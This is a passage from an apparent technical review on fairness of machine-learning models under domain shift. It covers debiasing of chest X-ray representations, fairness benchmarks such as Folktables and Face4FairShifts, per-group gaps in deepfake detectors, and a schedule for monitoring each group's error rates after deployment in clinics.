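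Hiding the group from the whole representation widened the gap on four of the five tabular datasets and lowered the AUC by 0.07 to 0.19 on all five. Matching within labels worked better on every dataset except Communities and Crime, where one group had fewer than 80 examples for some labels.

On both X-ray tasks, however, even the stricter requirement roughly halved the gap, as one would expect from Yang and colleagues' results. Parikh and colleagues suspect that methods of this kind help when they leave some demographic information in place. Their X-ray results fit that explanation, since a classifier could still predict sex from the altered representations with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98. But the X-ray and tabular experiments differ in many other ways, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

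Askari and Golnari added more evidence from chest X-rays in November 2026. They took representations from two frozen medical image models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, and removed the information about age, sex and race that a linear classifier could use. On CheXpert, the underdiagnosis gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 0.167 to 0.054 with BiomedCLIP and from 0.136 to 0.101 with RAD-DINO. The AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.02. For patients aged 80 or over, BiomedCLIP's gap changed from −0.027 to +0.035, so they went from being better served than the largest group to being worse served. The intervals are based on three seeds. Each test used the same dataset as the training, so the study supports the link between encoded information and gaps but doesn't test whether fairness transfers.

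Neither study repeated Yang and colleagues' comparison of selection rules at outside hospitals. Their rule is still a reasonable way to choose between models of similar accuracy when no target labels exist. If prevalence differs between groups and equalized odds is the aim, Parikh and colleagues' analysis suggests changing step 2 by training one classifier to predict the group among sick people and another to predict it among healthy people. This avoids penalising a model for distinguishing sick people from healthy ones.

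### Public test beds and the shifts they contain

Developers need shared datasets to compare new methods. But a benchmark result is relevant to a particular hospital or bank only if the benchmark contains a similar kind of shift.

| Test bed | What differs between domains | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Folktables | American states and survey years | One country, tabular data |
| UTKFace and FairFace | Sources of the photographs | Both contain ordinary photographs |
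| FairFace, split into seven domains | Race of the people shown | Race can't also serve as the sensitive attribute |
| Face4FairShifts | Photographs, art, cartoons and sketches | Annotators judged race from appearance |
| Chest X-ray collections | Hospitals, patients, equipment and labelling | Few record race |

Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt and colleagues released Folktables in 2021 to replace the ageing Adult dataset. It turns American Community Survey records into five prediction tasks, covering income, employment, public health insurance, moving home and commuting time. A developer can train a model on one state or year and test it on another. The shifts are real differences between populations, not products of resampling. They include the changes in features between states and in income over time described in the section on forecasting parity. Folktables can't be used to test whether a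 method works with new equipment or new kinds of image.

Face4FairShifts tests a much larger change. Its photographs come from CelebA, and the images in its other domains come from existing collections and web searches. At least three annotators labelled each image, and the dataset uses the majority label. Because the annotators judged race from appearance, the group labels can contain the proxy errors described earlier.

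Lin and colleagues compared six methods for recognising older people, using each domain in turn as the unseen target. The equalized odds gap is the sum of the differences between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate.

| Method | Accuracy, gender test | Gap between women and men | Accuracy, race test | Gap between Black and non-Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | 78.9% | 0.143 | 72.3% | 0.169 |
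| EIIL | 76.1% | 0.152 | 69.1% | 0.153 |
| FVAE | 74.6% | 0.154 | 72.8% | 0.177 |
| FATDM | 81.4% | 0.152 | 73.3% | 0.145 |
| FLAIR | 82.3% | 0.148 | 74.2% | 0.151 |
| FEDORA | 82.2% | 0.132 | 74.5% | 0.146 |

FEDORA did well in both tests, but FATDM matched it on race, and many of the differences are small for averages of three runs.

The comparison leaves out an ordinary model, which matters because ordinary training did better than all six fairness methods in a separate experiment in the same paper, recognising older people in unseen domains with 88.0% accuracy. Group DRO reached 88.2%, but its F1 score, which is low when a model finds few of the positives, was 3.75 out of 100. It must have classified almost everyone as not old. Such a model would have almost no gap between groups, so a small gap on this dataset means little without each group's true positive rate.

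Medical imaging has fewer tests of this kind for large pretrained models. The review *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) concludes that how developers adapt a model affects the balance of accuracy and fairness more than which model they start with. It also concludes that these models still lack comprehensive fairness benchmarks.

### More accurate deepfake detectors with wider gaps

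A method designed to work in new domains may improve accuracy there without narrowing the gaps between groups. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FairReL* with detectors that classify faces as real or computer-altered. They trained each detector on FaceForensics++ and tested it on three other collections. The six groups were white, Asian and Black men and women. They fixed the decision threshold on source validation data, so no method could narrow its gap by adjusting the threshold to the test set.

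The table gives results on DFDC, the hardest of the three datasets. The gap is the largest difference between groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate.

| Detector | Aim | AUC | Worst-case gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary training | Accuracy at the source | 62.4 | 39.5 |
| GenD | Accuracy in new domains | 66.9 | 41.4 |
| FairAdapter | Fairness | 62.2 | 33.2 |
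| FairReL | Both | 66.3 | 30.0 |

GenD raised the AUC by 4.5 points over ordinary training, but its gap was about 2 points wider. The AUC rose in all six groups, from 62.9 to 67.9 for white men and from 61.3 to 65.8 for Black women, so the groups stayed about as far apart. On the other two collections, GenD had a higher AUC and a smaller gap than ordinary training. Better accuracy in a new domain therefore does not predict whether the gap will shrink.

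FairReL, Lu and colleagues' method, penalises differences between groups in the part of the network that fine-tuning changes. It had the smallest gap on all three collections. Compared with GenD on DFDC, its AUC was 0.6 to 0.8 points lower for white men and white women and 0.2 to 1.2 points higher for the other four groups. This mild trade-off is visible only in the separate figures for each group. A gap of 30 points would still be far too large for a service that accuses people of posting fake images.

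### Monitor each group after deployment

A model that passes its test can lose parity later, as prevalence, patients or equipment change. Yang and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring overall performance, each group's performance and clinical outcomes. They noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require outside validation of clinical AI models, which leaves much of this work to the hospital.

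How often to check depends on how fast the evidence arrives. Suppose a clinic screens 50 people from the minority each week, and 30% have the disease. The model's acceptance rate is available at once, and four weeks of data measure it to within about 0.06. The true positive rate takes about seven weeks to reach 100 sick people, which gives a margin of 0.08, and longer if diagnoses are slow. A sensible schedule would be:

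- **Every month:** each group's acceptance rate, number of people and share of missing or unusual inputs.
- **Every quarter, or once enough outcomes arrive:** each group's true and false positive rates, positive predictive value and prevalence.
- **Before any known change takes effect:** error rates on a labelled sample that includes the new scanner, form, clinic or diagnostic rule.

Ordinary records may not contain the outcomes needed to measure parity. In the screening example, the model flags 310 of every 1,000 people, and 60 of the other 690 have the disease. If only flagged people get a follow-up test, the clinic never learns about those 60, and the true positive rate appears to be 100% in every group. The clinic can offer the test to a random sample of unflagged people from each group. Among 200 of them, it would expect to find about 17 missed cases, and it can scale that number up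 to all unflagged people to estimate the actual true positive rate.

Frequent checks also raise false alarms. A clinic that checks four rates in two groups every month makes 96 comparisons a year. With 95% limits, about five would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. Limits of three standard errors would reduce this to about one false alarm in four years, but with 100 sick people the clinic would miss any change in the true positive rate smaller than 0.12. The clinic can add a yearly check on the accumulated data to catch slower drift.

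An alarm should start an investigation, because retraining is not always the right response.

| What the clinic sees | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rates move apart, but error rates hold | Prevalence changed in one group | Keep the model if the aim is equalized odds; reset thresholds if it is demographic parity |
| One group's error rates cross the agreed limit, and a second sample confirms it | The link between features and label changed, or its patients did | Have staff review that group's cases, and retrain on recent data |
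| Every group's error rates worsen by the same amount | A change that affects everyone | Retrain, even though the gap is unchanged |
| Error rates change straight after new equipment or a new diagnostic rule | New kinds of input, or labels with a new meaning | Stop relying on the affected predictions, then collect labels and retrain |

Retraining changes a model, so its earlier test results no longer apply. Before switching, the clinic should compare the old and new models for each group, using recent patients who were in neither model's training data.
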